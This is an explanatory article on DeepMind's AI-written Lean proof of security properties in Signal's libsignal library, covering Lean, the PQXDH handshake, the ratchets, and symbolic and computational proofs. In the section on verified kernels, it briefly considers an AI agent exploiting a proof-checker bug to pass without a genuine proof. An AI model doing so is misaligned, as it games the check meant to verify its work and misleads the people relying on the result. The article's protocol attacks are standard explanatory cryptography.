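# Google DeepMind's AI-written proof of Signal's cryptographic code in Lean

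## What DeepMind announced, and what a machine-checked proof is

Signal is a messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, announced that AI agents had written a mathematical proof about the app's encryption code. The agents run within DeepMind's AlphaProof Code framework and wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a mathematical argument step by step.

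Google DeepMind's proof shows that the machine code of Signal's encryption library for 64-bit ARM processors has the main security properties that the Signal protocol's designers intended for two-person conversations. The result depends on stated assumptions, chiefly that the underlying ciphers and key exchanges are sound. It doesn't cover group chats or the phone apps, among other things.

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) presented the work on DeepMind's blog in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. The technical paper, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), appeared the same day. Its nine authors are Swarat Chaudhuri, Andrew Ferraiuolo, Anton Kovsharov, Tej Chajed, Charles Sutton and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, and Sam Schlesinger, Karn Seth and Jonathan Katz of Google. They released the Lean code with the paper and reported that the project took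 four weeks.

AlphaProof Code applies Lean to software. Its name recalls AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that wrote Lean proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, according to *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

### The app, the protocol and the library

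"Signal" can refer to an app, a protocol or a code library, and headlines about the proof have confused the three. The app is what people install on a phone, including its contact list, notifications and typing screen. The Signal protocol is a set of rules for which keys two devices exchange, how they combine them and when they replace them. Any company may write its own software to follow the protocol, and WhatsApp and Google Messages both use it. The library, libsignal, is the code Signal's own programmers wrote to implement those rules, mainly in the language Rust. The Signal app relies on libsignal for its encryption, and Chaudhuri and colleagues call the library the protocol's reference implementation, meaning the version that others can use as a model.

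Their theorems are about a small command-line program that the researchers linked with libsignal to get one compiled file to reason about. Such a program is usually called a harness, and EconoTimes' headline, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), describes it accurately. The title of Ferreira (2026), *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, could equally describe a proof about the protocol's design, as could the title of DeepMind's own post. Most earlier work on protocols of this kind covered only the design, so the ambiguous titles obscure what is new here.

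The confusion does more harm with WhatsApp. 9to5Mac reported in a headline that the analysis proved "Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure", but WhatsApp adopted the protocol, and the proof covers Signal's library. A programming mistake in WhatsApp's software would be no less likely after 10 November than before, which is why VPNLab's editorial team (2026), in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, concluded that people learn nothing new about WhatsApp from the work. That may be a little too strict. Proving that a program that follows the protocol is secure is evidence in favour of the protocol, which WhatsApp also uses, though not in favour of any other program that tries to implement it.

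### Proving instead of testing

Programmers usually check code in three ways. They test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. They have someone other than the author review it. And they, or increasingly AI systems, search it for bugs. All three methods find flaws, but when they find none, the code may still have flaws that they missed.

Even a simple program can pass thousands of tests and still be wrong. Suppose a program finds the midpoint of two whole numbers, each stored in 64 bits, by adding them and halving the sum. A tester who tries a few thousand pairs of ordinary size will see the right answer every time. But when the two numbers add up to 2^64 or more, the sum no longer fits in 64 bits, so the processor drops the top digit and the result is far too small. Testing every pair would take about 10^22 years at a billion pairs a second, since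 there are 2^128 pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

Anyone trying to prove the program correct runs into this problem at once. The proof requires the sum of every possible pair to fit in 64 bits, and some sums don't, so it fails at the step where the bug is. Restricting the inputs to numbers below 2^63 allows a one-line proof that covers all the remaining pairs. The programmer can then either fix the code or make sure that larger numbers never reach it.

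This is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a precisely stated property instead of testing it on examples. It is particularly important for cryptographic code, because an attacker may exploit a flaw that ordinary use would never trigger. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, an account of the company's own verification work, gives the examples of a single arithmetic error and a missing check on the length of some data, either of which can undermine a sound design. Shipped code is also much harder to read than the algorithm in the published standard, because programmers have rearranged it for speed and for particular processors.

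The precisely stated property is the specification. For the midpoint program, it would be that for all *a* and *b* below 2^63, the output is half of *a* + *b*, rounded down. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that a proof rules out every bug or attack that would violate the specified properties. A bug can still survive if it violates a property nobody wrote down, or if it is in a part of the system that the proof assumes to be correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about the method but complains that verified systems turn out to have bugs, and that people mean very different things by "formally verified". This is partly because the same term is used for verifying code and for verifying an abstract design, as Wayne (2019) explained in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*.

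### A theorem in Lean

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs for the computer to check. Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, introduced its creator, Leonardo de Moura, as a distinguished scientist at Amazon Web Services and chief architect of the Lean Focused Research Organization. De Moura began Lean in 2013, according to the project's slides (Lean, 2026), after finding that with an earlier automatic tool, minor edits to the code broke proofs about whole programs. Many mathematicians have since adopted Lean. Computer science has been slower to build a shared stock of definitions, and *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) aims to supply one. Kohli is also a co-author of that paper.

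Slides by de Moura contain a theorem short enough to read in full. It concerns zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, which a general-purpose AI translated into Lean and then proved correct. With the names shortened, the statement is:

```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

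The statement means that if you compress any sequence of bytes shorter than 1024 × 1024 × 1024 bytes (one gigabyte in binary units) at any level from 0 to 255, then decompress the result, the decompression succeeds and returns exactly the original bytes. The brackets hold the conditions, and the last line is the conclusion. The proof would come afterwards and can be any length.

The statement also guarantees less than it appears to. A "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without saving any space. It covers only files that the compressor produced, so it guarantees nothing about damaged or malicious files. These gaps are not faults in the proof, but anyone who wants those guarantees has to state them as further theorems. For Signal, the statements must also describe an attacker and what the attacker can do, which takes much more than three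 lines.

### Why the author of a proof does not matter

A formal security proof from a language model can be accepted, even though such models readily produce plausible nonsense, because every step can be checked. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a formal proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, some statement *A* and the statement that *A* implies the new one. Finding such a list can take genius or, lately, a great deal of computing. Checking it is the routine work of confirming that each line meets this definition, whether a professor, a student or a machine wrote it.

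Lean's rules are richer than Hilbert's, but the division of labour is the same. Whoever writes a proof uses commands that turn the current goal into simpler ones until none is left, and these commands may involve any amount of automation. This process produces a complete record of the argument, which a small component called the kernel checks against the rules. In other slides, de Moura gives a deliberately bad proof that 3 is odd. To prove that a number n is odd, one must supply a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. The bad proof supplies k = 2, which gives 5 instead of 3, so the kernel rejects it. As long as the kernel is correct, a reader doesn't need to trust the automation or the AI.

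In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. This gap made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example of the bug.

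More troublingly, nanoda, a separate checker written by a different programmer in a different language, had also accepted the proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the whole idea of checking proofs with a second program, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. De Moura replies that the fake proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura seems to be right about this case. Paulson's wider observation stands, but its significance is hard to judge because errors of this kind have been so rare.

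*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a release, available by the time of DeepMind's announcement, with four additional kernels and a single command that checks a proof with all of them. One of the four comes with a proof of its own consistency, which rules out programming mistakes like July's in the kernel's code, though a bug in the compiler that builds it could still cause problems. An AI agent might also exploit a kernel bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner, who supervised the writing of the kernel with the consistency proof, had not seen any agent try this unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

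A reader looking for errors should probably check the theorem's statement rather than the kernel. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), lists the statement as the first thing to examine and gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write it in Lean, as a statement about all natural numbers, compiles without errors. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would be discovered because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse, because the proof succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed.

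Buzzard also insists that people run the check themselves, which can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### How long the proof is

The Signal proof is about half that size, though DeepMind's own pages give different figures. The description attached to the blog post, which search engines and social networks display, gives "over three million lines". The post itself gives over six million, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, and the paper's abstract gives about 6.5 million. Neither the abstract nor the press coverage explains the smaller figure, and the paper's number is the one to use.

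The proof's length is a poor measure of how strong the result is, since a clumsy proof is longer than a neat one. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's post, asked who would read it all, given that a paperback holds about 10,000 lines. By that measure the proof would fill 650 paperbacks. Nobody has to read them to trust the theorem, because the kernel checks every line. People do need to read the specifications and the definitions of what each ARM instruction does, which Chaudhuri and colleagues list separately. These total about 26,000 lines, or fewer than three paperbacks. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from those lines, but it cannot check whether they describe Signal's security, or an ARM processor, correctly.

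## How Signal sets up and renews keys, and the properties it promises

Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs establish four properties of libsignal: handshake secrecy, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. All four are about keys, the secret strings of bytes that encrypt and decrypt messages. Most of the difficulty comes from what an attacker can do after stealing some of them. Two phones agree on their first key in a handshake called PQXDH. They then produce a new key for every message with a method called the Triple Ratchet.

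### PQXDH: agreeing on the first key

Suppose Alice wants to write to Bob for the first time, while Bob's phone is off and an eavesdropper is recording everything on the network. They can still agree on a secret by Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both know a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Alice picks a secret number *a*, her private key, and publishes her public key *aG*, the sum of *a* copies of *G*. Bob does the same with *b* and *bG*. Alice can then compute *a*(*bG*) and Bob *b*(*aG*), which are the same point. The eavesdropper has only *aG* and *bG*, and nobody knows a practical way to compute the shared point from those on an ordinary computer.

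A large enough quantum computer could compute *a* from *aG*. PQXDH therefore adds a second method, a key encapsulation mechanism, which has no known practical quantum attack. Alice's phone feeds one of Bob's public keys into an algorithm that returns a random secret and a ciphertext containing it. Bob's phone recovers the secret from the ciphertext with the matching private key.

Since Bob may be offline, Bob's phone stores a set of public keys on Signal's server in advance. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) calls most of them prekeys because Bob publishes them before the handshake begins.

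| Bob's public key | How long it lasts | Does Bob sign it with the identity key? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key (IK_B) | Long term | No |
| Signed prekey (SPK_B) | For example, a week or a month | Yes |
| One-time prekeys (OPK_B) | One handshake each | No |
| Last-resort post-quantum prekey | For example, a week or a month | Yes |
| One-time post-quantum prekeys | One handshake each | Yes |

Alice's phone downloads Bob's identity key, the signed prekey and one post-quantum prekey, which is the last-resort one only if the one-time ones have run out. It also gets a one-time elliptic-curve prekey if any are left. It checks the signatures and stops if one is wrong. Then it generates a fresh key pair for this handshake alone, EK_A, and computes the following, where IK_A is Alice's own identity key:

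```
DH1 = DH(IK_A, SPK_B)
DH2 = DH(EK_A, IK_B)
DH3 = DH(EK_A, SPK_B)
DH4 = DH(EK_A, OPK_B)    (only if there was a one-time prekey)
SS  = the secret encapsulated for Bob's post-quantum prekey
SK  = KDF(DH1 || DH2 || DH3 || DH4 || SS)
```

The double bars join the values end to end. KDF is a key derivation function, which turns them into 32 bytes that look random to anyone missing even one of the secret inputs. The result, SK, is the session key.

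DH1 and DH2 authenticate Alice and Bob to each other. Apart from Bob, only someone with Alice's private identity key can compute DH1, and apart from Alice, only someone with Bob's can compute DH2. DH3 and DH4 involve only keys that the phones will later delete, so someone who steals the identity keys after that can't compute DH3 or DH4. SS keeps SK secret from an attacker who records the handshake now and gets a quantum computer later.

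Alice's phone deletes the private half of EK_A and all the intermediate values. It sends Bob the two public keys IK_A and EK_A, the ciphertext containing SS, a note of which prekeys it used, and a first encrypted message. Bob's phone repeats the calculation using his private keys and tries to decrypt the message. If that works, both phones have SK, and Bob's phone deletes the private halves of any one-time prekeys used. The encryption also covers the two identity keys, so decryption fails if the phones have different values for either key.

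The signatures on the prekeys protect against a dishonest server. Kret and Schmidt describe an attack that would work without them. Whoever runs the server makes false prekeys, keeps their private halves and gives the public halves to Alice as Bob's. That person can then compute every input to SK except DH2, which requires the private half of either Bob's identity key or Alice's fresh one. If they later steal Bob's private identity key, they can compute DH2 as well and read what Alice sent. With signatures, Alice's phone rejects the false prekeys at the start.

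The one-time elliptic-curve prekeys have no signature, so a dishonest server could still forge them. It would gain little, since DH3 and SS depend on keys that Bob signed. Forging one has about the same effect as handing out none, which the server can do anyway.

Signatures could also have replaced DH1 and DH2 as evidence of who is talking. Kret and Schmidt decided against this partly to preserve deniability. A signature is lasting proof that its owner signed something. With Diffie-Hellman, Alice and Bob can each compute all the results, so either could have invented the whole exchange alone, and neither can use it to prove to a third person that the other took part.

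### The Double Ratchet: a new key for every message

If the phones encrypted a whole conversation with SK, anyone who stole SK could read all of it. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) describes how Signal avoids this with a hash chain and a repeated Diffie-Hellman exchange.

The hash chain produces the key for each message. A phone holds a chain key and derives two values from it with HMAC, a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. Perrin and colleagues suggest this:

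```
message key    = HMAC(chain key, 1)
next chain key = HMAC(chain key, 2)
```

The phone encrypts one message with the message key, then deletes both that key and the old chain key. HMAC is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so someone who steals the current chain key can't recover earlier ones. The mechanism is called a ratchet, after a gear that turns only one way. The thief can still compute every later key in the chain.

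The Diffie-Hellman step replaces the chain itself. Each phone has a ratchet key pair and puts the public half in the header of every message it sends. When a message from Alice arrives with a new ratchet key, Bob's phone combines that key with its current private key to get the chain for reading Alice's messages. It then generates a new key pair and combines the new private key with Alice's new public key to get the chain for Bob's replies. Alice's phone does the same when the next reply arrives, and the phones keep alternating for as long as the conversation lasts.

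The phones don't use the Diffie-Hellman results directly as chain keys. They feed each result into a root key:

```
new root key, new chain key = KDF(root key, Diffie-Hellman result)
```

An attacker therefore needs both the previous root key and the latest Diffie-Hellman result to compute a new chain. The Double Ratchet takes its first root key from the handshake, and Bob's signed prekey is also his first ratchet key.

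Messages sometimes arrive late or out of order, so each header also contains the message's number in its chain and the length of the sender's previous chain. If message 4 arrives before message 3, the phone computes and stores the key for message 3, then decrypts message 4. Perrin and colleagues recommend limiting the number of stored keys, for example to 1,000, and deleting them after a while.

### SPQR and the Triple Ratchet

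The hash chain is safe against quantum computers, but the Diffie-Hellman step isn't. Someone who recorded a conversation, stole the keys once and later got a quantum computer could follow every key update after the theft. To prevent this, Connell and Schmidt (2025) announced a second ratchet, the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet (SPQR), in *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets*. It gets its fresh secrets from ML-KEM, a standardised key encapsulation mechanism.

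A Diffie-Hellman public key is 32 bytes, small enough to send with every message. In the version of ML-KEM that SPQR uses, the public key is 1,184 bytes and the ciphertext sent in reply is 1,088 bytes. Because these are too large to send with every message, SPQR splits them into 32-byte chunks and sends one chunk with each message.

If SPQR only split a key into plain chunks, an attacker could stop the key from ever arriving by always blocking the third one. SPQR therefore uses an erasure code, which keeps generating new chunks, and any large enough set of them can rebuild the original data. In the specification of this exchange, *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* (Schmidt, 2025), the longest item needs 36 chunks and there are 65,536 different chunks to send. An attacker would have to block more than 99.9% of the messages to stop the exchange, and users would notice.

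The exchange is called a braid because Alice and Bob send their long pieces at the same time. Alice's phone first sends a short header containing a 32-byte seed from the public key and a hash of the whole key. Bob's phone can compute most of the ciphertext from the header alone. Alice then sends the rest of the public key while Bob sends the first part of the ciphertext, and Bob finishes with a short second part. Schmidt gives 3 chunks for the header, 36 for the rest of the key, 30 for the first part of the ciphertext and 5 for the second, including the codes that authenticate the header and the ciphertext. One exchange therefore takes at least 74 messages, 39 from Alice and 35 from Bob. They then swap roles for the next exchange.

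Signal's developers could have produced new secrets faster by letting Alice's phone send a second and third public key before Bob had answered the first. They simulated several such designs and found that these generally made more messages vulnerable to a single theft. Alice's phone would have to keep the private keys for all the unfinished exchanges, so a thief who stole them could compute several future secrets.

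SPQR runs beside the Double Ratchet, and the combination is the Triple Ratchet. The phones expand SK into two separate starting keys, one for each ratchet. For every message, each ratchet supplies a message key, and the phone mixes the two:

```
encryption key = KDF(Double Ratchet message key, SPQR message key)
```

An attacker needs both message keys to compute the encryption key. The elliptic curve still protects the conversation if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM, and ML-KEM still protects it if someone builds a large quantum computer.

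Signal couldn't update every phone at once, so Connell and Schmidt let a session fall back to the Double Ratchet alone if the other phone didn't yet support SPQR. A phone can fall back only when it receives its first message from the other phone. If an attacker stripped out the SPQR data to force a fallback, the message's authentication code would no longer be valid, and the receiving phone would reject the message.

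### What the four properties mean

Handshake secrecy means that when Alice completes PQXDH using Bob's real identity key, nobody except Alice and Bob learns SK. In the strict form that cryptographers prefer, an attacker can't even tell SK from 32 random bytes. The property covers only SK, not the message keys derived from it. It depends on which private keys the attacker has stolen. If the phones used a one-time prekey of either kind and Bob's phone deleted it, stealing Bob's other keys later doesn't reveal SK. If they used no one-time prekey, stealing Bob's identity key and both of his longer-lasting prekeys reveals SK.

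Authentication means that if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, then someone with Alice's private keys sent it to Bob. Secrecy alone doesn't guarantee this, because Bob could share a secret key with an impostor. Authentication doesn't guarantee that the identity key belongs to the person Bob has in mind. To check that, Alice and Bob have to compare their identity keys some other way, for instance by scanning a QR code when they meet.

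Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) shows how much depends on that comparison. The company modelled three messages under PQXDH's predecessor, X3DH, which lacks the post-quantum secret, followed by the Double Ratchet, and checked each message for secrecy and authentication. All six checks failed when the attacker could swap the identity keys, but when the attacker couldn't, only the authentication of Alice's first message failed. Symbolic Software attributes this remaining failure to the design, since Bob may be offline and contributes nothing fresh until the first reply. For example, Kret and Schmidt note that if Alice's phone didn't use a one-time prekey, an attacker can send Bob a copy of the first message and Bob's phone will accept it again.

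Authentication is the only part of the handshake that PQXDH does not protect against quantum computers. An attacker who had a quantum computer during the handshake could compute Alice's private identity key from her public one and impersonate her. An attacker who recorded the handshake and got a quantum computer later could not impersonate her in that handshake.

Forward secrecy means that an attacker who copies the keys on a phone still can't decrypt messages whose keys the phone had already deleted, even if the attacker recorded those messages. If Bob's chat history is still on the phone, a thief can read it there, so forward secrecy matters for messages that Bob has deleted. It fails if the thief can recover deleted keys from the phone's storage.

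Post-compromise security means that after an attacker has copied the keys and lost access to the phone, later messages become secret again once the two phones have mixed in a new secret that the attacker doesn't know. Connell and Schmidt call it the mirror image of forward secrecy, which keeps earlier messages secret if keys are stolen later. A phone can provide forward secrecy immediately and by itself, by hashing its keys and deleting the old ones. Post-compromise security takes longer because it requires fresh random numbers and an exchange with the other phone. Said, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *From Specs to Apps*, accordingly attribute only forward secrecy to the hash chain, and both properties to the Diffie-Hellman step.

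### Ten messages and one theft

In this example, Alice and Bob take turns sending messages, Alice the odd-numbered ones and Bob the even-numbered ones, so every message brings a new ratchet key. Each key pair is named after its owner and the message that first carries its public key, so A5 is the pair whose public key arrives with Alice's message 5. Right after Bob's phone decrypts message 5, an attacker copies the phone's entire state for this session. From then on, the attacker only eavesdrops on the conversation.

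By then, Bob's phone has already generated B6 and computed the chain for message 6, because the algorithm does both as soon as a new key arrives from Alice. The attacker therefore has the private half of B6, the current root key and the current chain keys of both ratchets.

| Message | Diffie-Hellman pair behind its key | Can the attacker read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Older pairs | No, Bob's phone has deleted the keys |
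| 6 (Bob) | B6 and A5 | Yes, the chain key was in the stolen state |
| 7 (Alice) | A7 and B6 | Yes, using the private half of B6 |
| 8 (Bob) | B8 and A7 | No, both private halves are unknown |
| 9 and 10 | A9 and B8, then B10 and A9 | No |

The attacker can still read message 7, even though Alice's phone generated A7 after the theft and the attacker doesn't have its private half. A Diffie-Hellman calculation needs only one of the two private halves, and the attacker has Bob's. Secrecy returns with message 8, the first whose key comes from two pairs whose private halves are both unknown to the attacker.

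Perrin and colleagues mention a variant in which a phone waits to generate its new ratchet key until it is about to send a message, which they expect to improve security slightly. In this example, the variant would prevent the attacker from reading any of the ten messages, because B6 wouldn't exist yet when the attacker copied the state.

In other cases the attacker could read more. If Bob had sent messages 6 to 10 without a reply from Alice, all five keys would have come from the stolen chain, and the attacker could have read every message. The number of exposed messages depends on how soon the other person replies, and it has no upper limit. If one of Alice's earlier messages had gone missing, Bob's phone might still be storing its key, and the attacker could use that key to decrypt a recording of the message. If the attacker had also taken Bob's identity key and prekeys, and the handshake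 had used no one-time prekey, the attacker could work out SK and read message 1. Message 2 would still be safe, because by then both phones had contributed fresh keys that they later deleted.

SPQR doesn't help with recovery in so short a conversation, because its first exchange needs at least 74 messages. The attacker can therefore compute SPQR's share of the key for messages 6 to 10. Only the elliptic curve protects messages 8 to 10, so an attacker who kept the recordings could read them after getting a quantum computer. According to Perrin and colleagues, recovery that withstands quantum computers takes two new SPQR secrets. One isn't always enough, since an attacker may break into a phone in the middle of an exchange and copy the private key for that exchange too.

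All this assumes that the attacker only listens after the theft. Suppose instead that the attacker can also intercept messages, and stops message 7 before it reaches Bob. The attacker decrypts it with the stolen keys, generates a new key pair, and writes a replacement message 7 with the same text but the attacker's public key in place of A7. Bob's phone accepts the replacement, because the attacker has every key needed to encrypt and authenticate it. The phone then generates B8 as before, but combines it with the attacker's public key. The attacker has the matching private key, and so can compute the same result and read message 8.

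The attacker now re-encrypts message 8 for Alice, again with a substitute ratchet key, and continues this way in both directions. Each phone keeps generating fresh secrets, but it shares them with the attacker. SPQR doesn't necessarily end the attack either. Its erasure code defeats an attacker who can only block messages, but this one writes every message that arrives and can leave out the chunks. Comparing identity keys wouldn't expose the attack, because they haven't changed. But the attacker can never stop, because Alice's and Bob's phones now hold different keys, and the first message to get through unaltered would fail to decrypt.

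For this reason Perrin and colleagues promise recovery only against a passive eavesdropper, and advise anyone who suspects a theft to replace their keys immediately. A thief who has Bob's private identity key can also ignore the old session and start new ones as Bob. Signal allows several sessions between the same two devices, and a separate layer, Sesame, decides which one to use. Said and colleagues point out that this rules out some stronger forms of post-compromise security. The conversation Alice sees on screen can draw on several sessions, so it may still be compromised after one of them has fully recovered.

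## Symbolic and computational proofs of Signal's security

Proving that a key stays secret requires defining what an attacker can do and what counts as learning the key. Cryptographers have two standard sets of definitions, the symbolic model and the computational model, and Chaudhuri and colleagues proved theorems in both. The symbolic model treats cryptographic operations as perfect, and the attacker can only combine messages by fixed rules. The computational model represents messages as strings of bits, the attacker can be any efficient algorithm, and a theorem limits the attacker's chance of success. The difference matters most for quantum computers, because DeepMind's theorems in the two models cover different attackers.

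### The symbolic model: messages as terms

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced the symbolic attacker in the early 1980s. A message in this model is a term, an expression such as enc(m, k), which stands for "m encrypted with the key k" and has no bytes or length. The attacker starts with some terms, such as everyone's public keys, and gets more by rules like these:

```
from enc(m, k) and k     get m
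from m and k             get enc(m, k)
from x                   get hash(x)
from a and bG            get abG
```

The attacker also sees every message on the network and can block it, repeat it or replace it with any other term the attacker has. But no rule lets the attacker get m from enc(m, k) without k, or x from hash(x). Decrypting without the key is therefore impossible in this model, whereas in reality it is only very difficult.

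A term is secret if the attacker can't obtain it through any sequence of steps. The attacker can start any number of sessions and build ever larger terms, so the number of possible sequences is infinite. Some tools deal with this by searching. Verifpal, which Symbolic Software used on Signal, replaces values in the protocol with others the attacker knows, then checks whether the attacker can now derive a secret, forge a message or break authentication. The number of combinations grows so fast that earlier versions of Verifpal never finished on the Signal model.

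A proof in Lean can use induction instead. For the key k, it might start from the claim that k never appears in a message except as the key of an encryption. The claim is true before anyone has sent anything. If every possible step by a user or the attacker keeps it true, it is true after any number of steps, and the attacker never gets k.

### The computational model: games and reductions

A computational proof is about a game between the attacker and a program called the challenger, which plays the part of the honest users. For the secrecy of a session key, the game goes like this:

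1. The challenger generates the users' keys and runs the protocol for them, while the attacker interferes as far as the rules allow.
2. The attacker chooses a finished session.
3. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, it gives the attacker the real session key, and on tails, 32 random bytes.
4. The attacker answers "real" or "random".

Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so cryptographers measure how far the attacker's answers depend on what the challenger gave it. This is the attacker's advantage:

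```
Adv(A) = | Pr[A answers "real", given the real key]
         − Pr[A answers "real", given random bytes] |
```

The advantage is 0 if the attacker can't tell the difference and 1 if it always can. Suppose an attacker has learned only the first bit of the session key, and answers "real" whenever that bit matches. It always answers "real" when given the real key, and does so half the time when given random bytes, so its advantage is 1/2. The game therefore detects the leak of a single bit, which the symbolic rules above can't express because in them the attacker either has a term or doesn't.

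No theorem can prove that an attacker's advantage is exactly 0, because an attacker might guess a private key by luck, and one with unlimited time could try every key. A computational theorem therefore covers only efficient attackers and allows them a tiny advantage.

Nobody knows how to prove such a limit from nothing. The proof instead shows that anyone who could win the game could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, and this step is called a reduction. For example, suppose that Alice and Bob exchange *aG* and *bG* while the attacker only listens, and use KDF(*abG*) as their key. The proof compares three versions of the game:

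```
Game 0: the attacker gets KDF(abG), the real key
Game 1: the attacker gets KDF(Z), where Z is a random point
Game 2: the attacker gets 32 random bytes
```

If the attacker answered "real" noticeably more often in Game 0 than in Game 1, one could use it to tell *abG* from a random point. One would take *aG*, *bG* and a point that might be either, give the attacker the KDF of that point, and see how it answers. Telling these points apart is the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, which is believed to be infeasible on an ordinary computer. In the same way, an attacker who could tell Game 1 from Game 2 could tell the KDF's output from random bytes. Adding the two steps gives

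```
Adv(A) ≤ Adv_DH + Adv_KDF
```

where the terms on the right are the best advantages that any efficient algorithm has against those two problems.

If there are *n* sessions and the attacker can choose which one to attack, a simple version of this proof requires guessing that session in advance, which makes the bound *n* times larger. If there are 2^20 sessions (about a million) and each term on the right is 2^-100, the attacker's advantage is at most 2^-79.

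A proof for Signal needs many more steps than this one because Signal's users reuse some keys across sessions and replace others constantly, and the attacker can steal keys partway through. Mistakes are easy to make in such a long argument. In *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reports that DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet. These faults were in the analysis, not in Signal's code.

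### One payment order in both models

Suppose Bob makes payments for Alice, and she sends him the order PAY 100. She encrypts it with a stream cipher, which flips some of the message's bits according to a secret key. Bob flips the same bits back to read it. They don't use an authentication code.

In the symbolic model, the order is enc(PAY 100, k). The attacker doesn't have k, so they can't encrypt any other order. One could therefore prove that Bob pays only amounts that Alice ordered.

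The real protocol is insecure because flipping one bit of the encrypted order flips the same bit of what Bob reads. Computers usually store the character "1" as 00110001 and "9" as 00111001. The attacker flips the one bit that differs, and Bob pays 900. This attack always wins a computational game in which the attacker's goal is to make Bob accept an order that Alice never sent, so no proof can succeed. Someone could add a rule for flipping bits to the symbolic model, but only after thinking of the attack. The computational game already allows every efficient attack, including those nobody has thought of.

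Alice and Bob now add an authentication code to each order. If the code is only 8 bits long, an attacker has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing it, and a 39% chance with 100 different guesses. A computational bound would include the probability of a correct guess. In the symbolic model, an 8-bit code is as secure as a 128-bit one, because the model has no rule that lets an attacker guess.

The attacker can still send Bob the unaltered order twice, so that he pays 200. No cipher prevents this, because the fault is in the protocol's logic. A symbolic proof would fail if the property required a separate order for each payment. The computational game defined above would miss the attack, because the attacker wins only with an order Alice never sent, and she did send this one. A researcher can detect the repeated order in either model by trying to prove the right property.

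Symbolic proofs miss more than computational ones, but they are usually much simpler because they don't involve probabilities. They can still reveal serious errors in software. DeepMind's researchers restored two bugs that Signal had fixed long before, and EconoTimes reports that each violated a symbolic theorem. Antipov says one made the program save an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two users reconnected. Both are mistakes in the protocol's logic, like Bob's failure to notice a repeated order, so a model without bytes can represent them.

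### What the attacker can do in DeepMind's proofs

*Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (anoni.net community, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the attacker in the paper. The attacker runs the network and the servers, and can steal people's long-term keys or even the complete state of one side of the conversation.

The attacker controls the servers and can choose which prekeys Alice's phone receives as Bob's, so Alice depends on her phone to check Bob's signatures. The theorems assume that both people already have each other's real identity keys. Without that assumption, the attacker could supply a false identity key with matching prekeys, and no theorem about secrecy would be true.

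An attacker who steals one side's complete state gets everything the thief copied from Bob's phone in the example of ten messages and one theft, and can therefore read some messages. If the game counted those as wins, the attacker would always win and the protocol could not be proved secure. The game must therefore list the keys that the attacker gets no credit for learning. Cryptographers call the remaining keys fresh.

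In that example, the attacker copied Bob's state just after message 5 and then only listened. The keys for messages 6 and 7 aren't fresh, since the attacker can compute them from the stolen state. The keys for messages 1 to 5 are fresh because Bob's phone had deleted them, and proving that they stay secret proves forward secrecy. The keys for messages 8 to 10 are fresh because they depend on new secrets, and proving that they stay secret proves post-compromise security. So one game can cover both properties.

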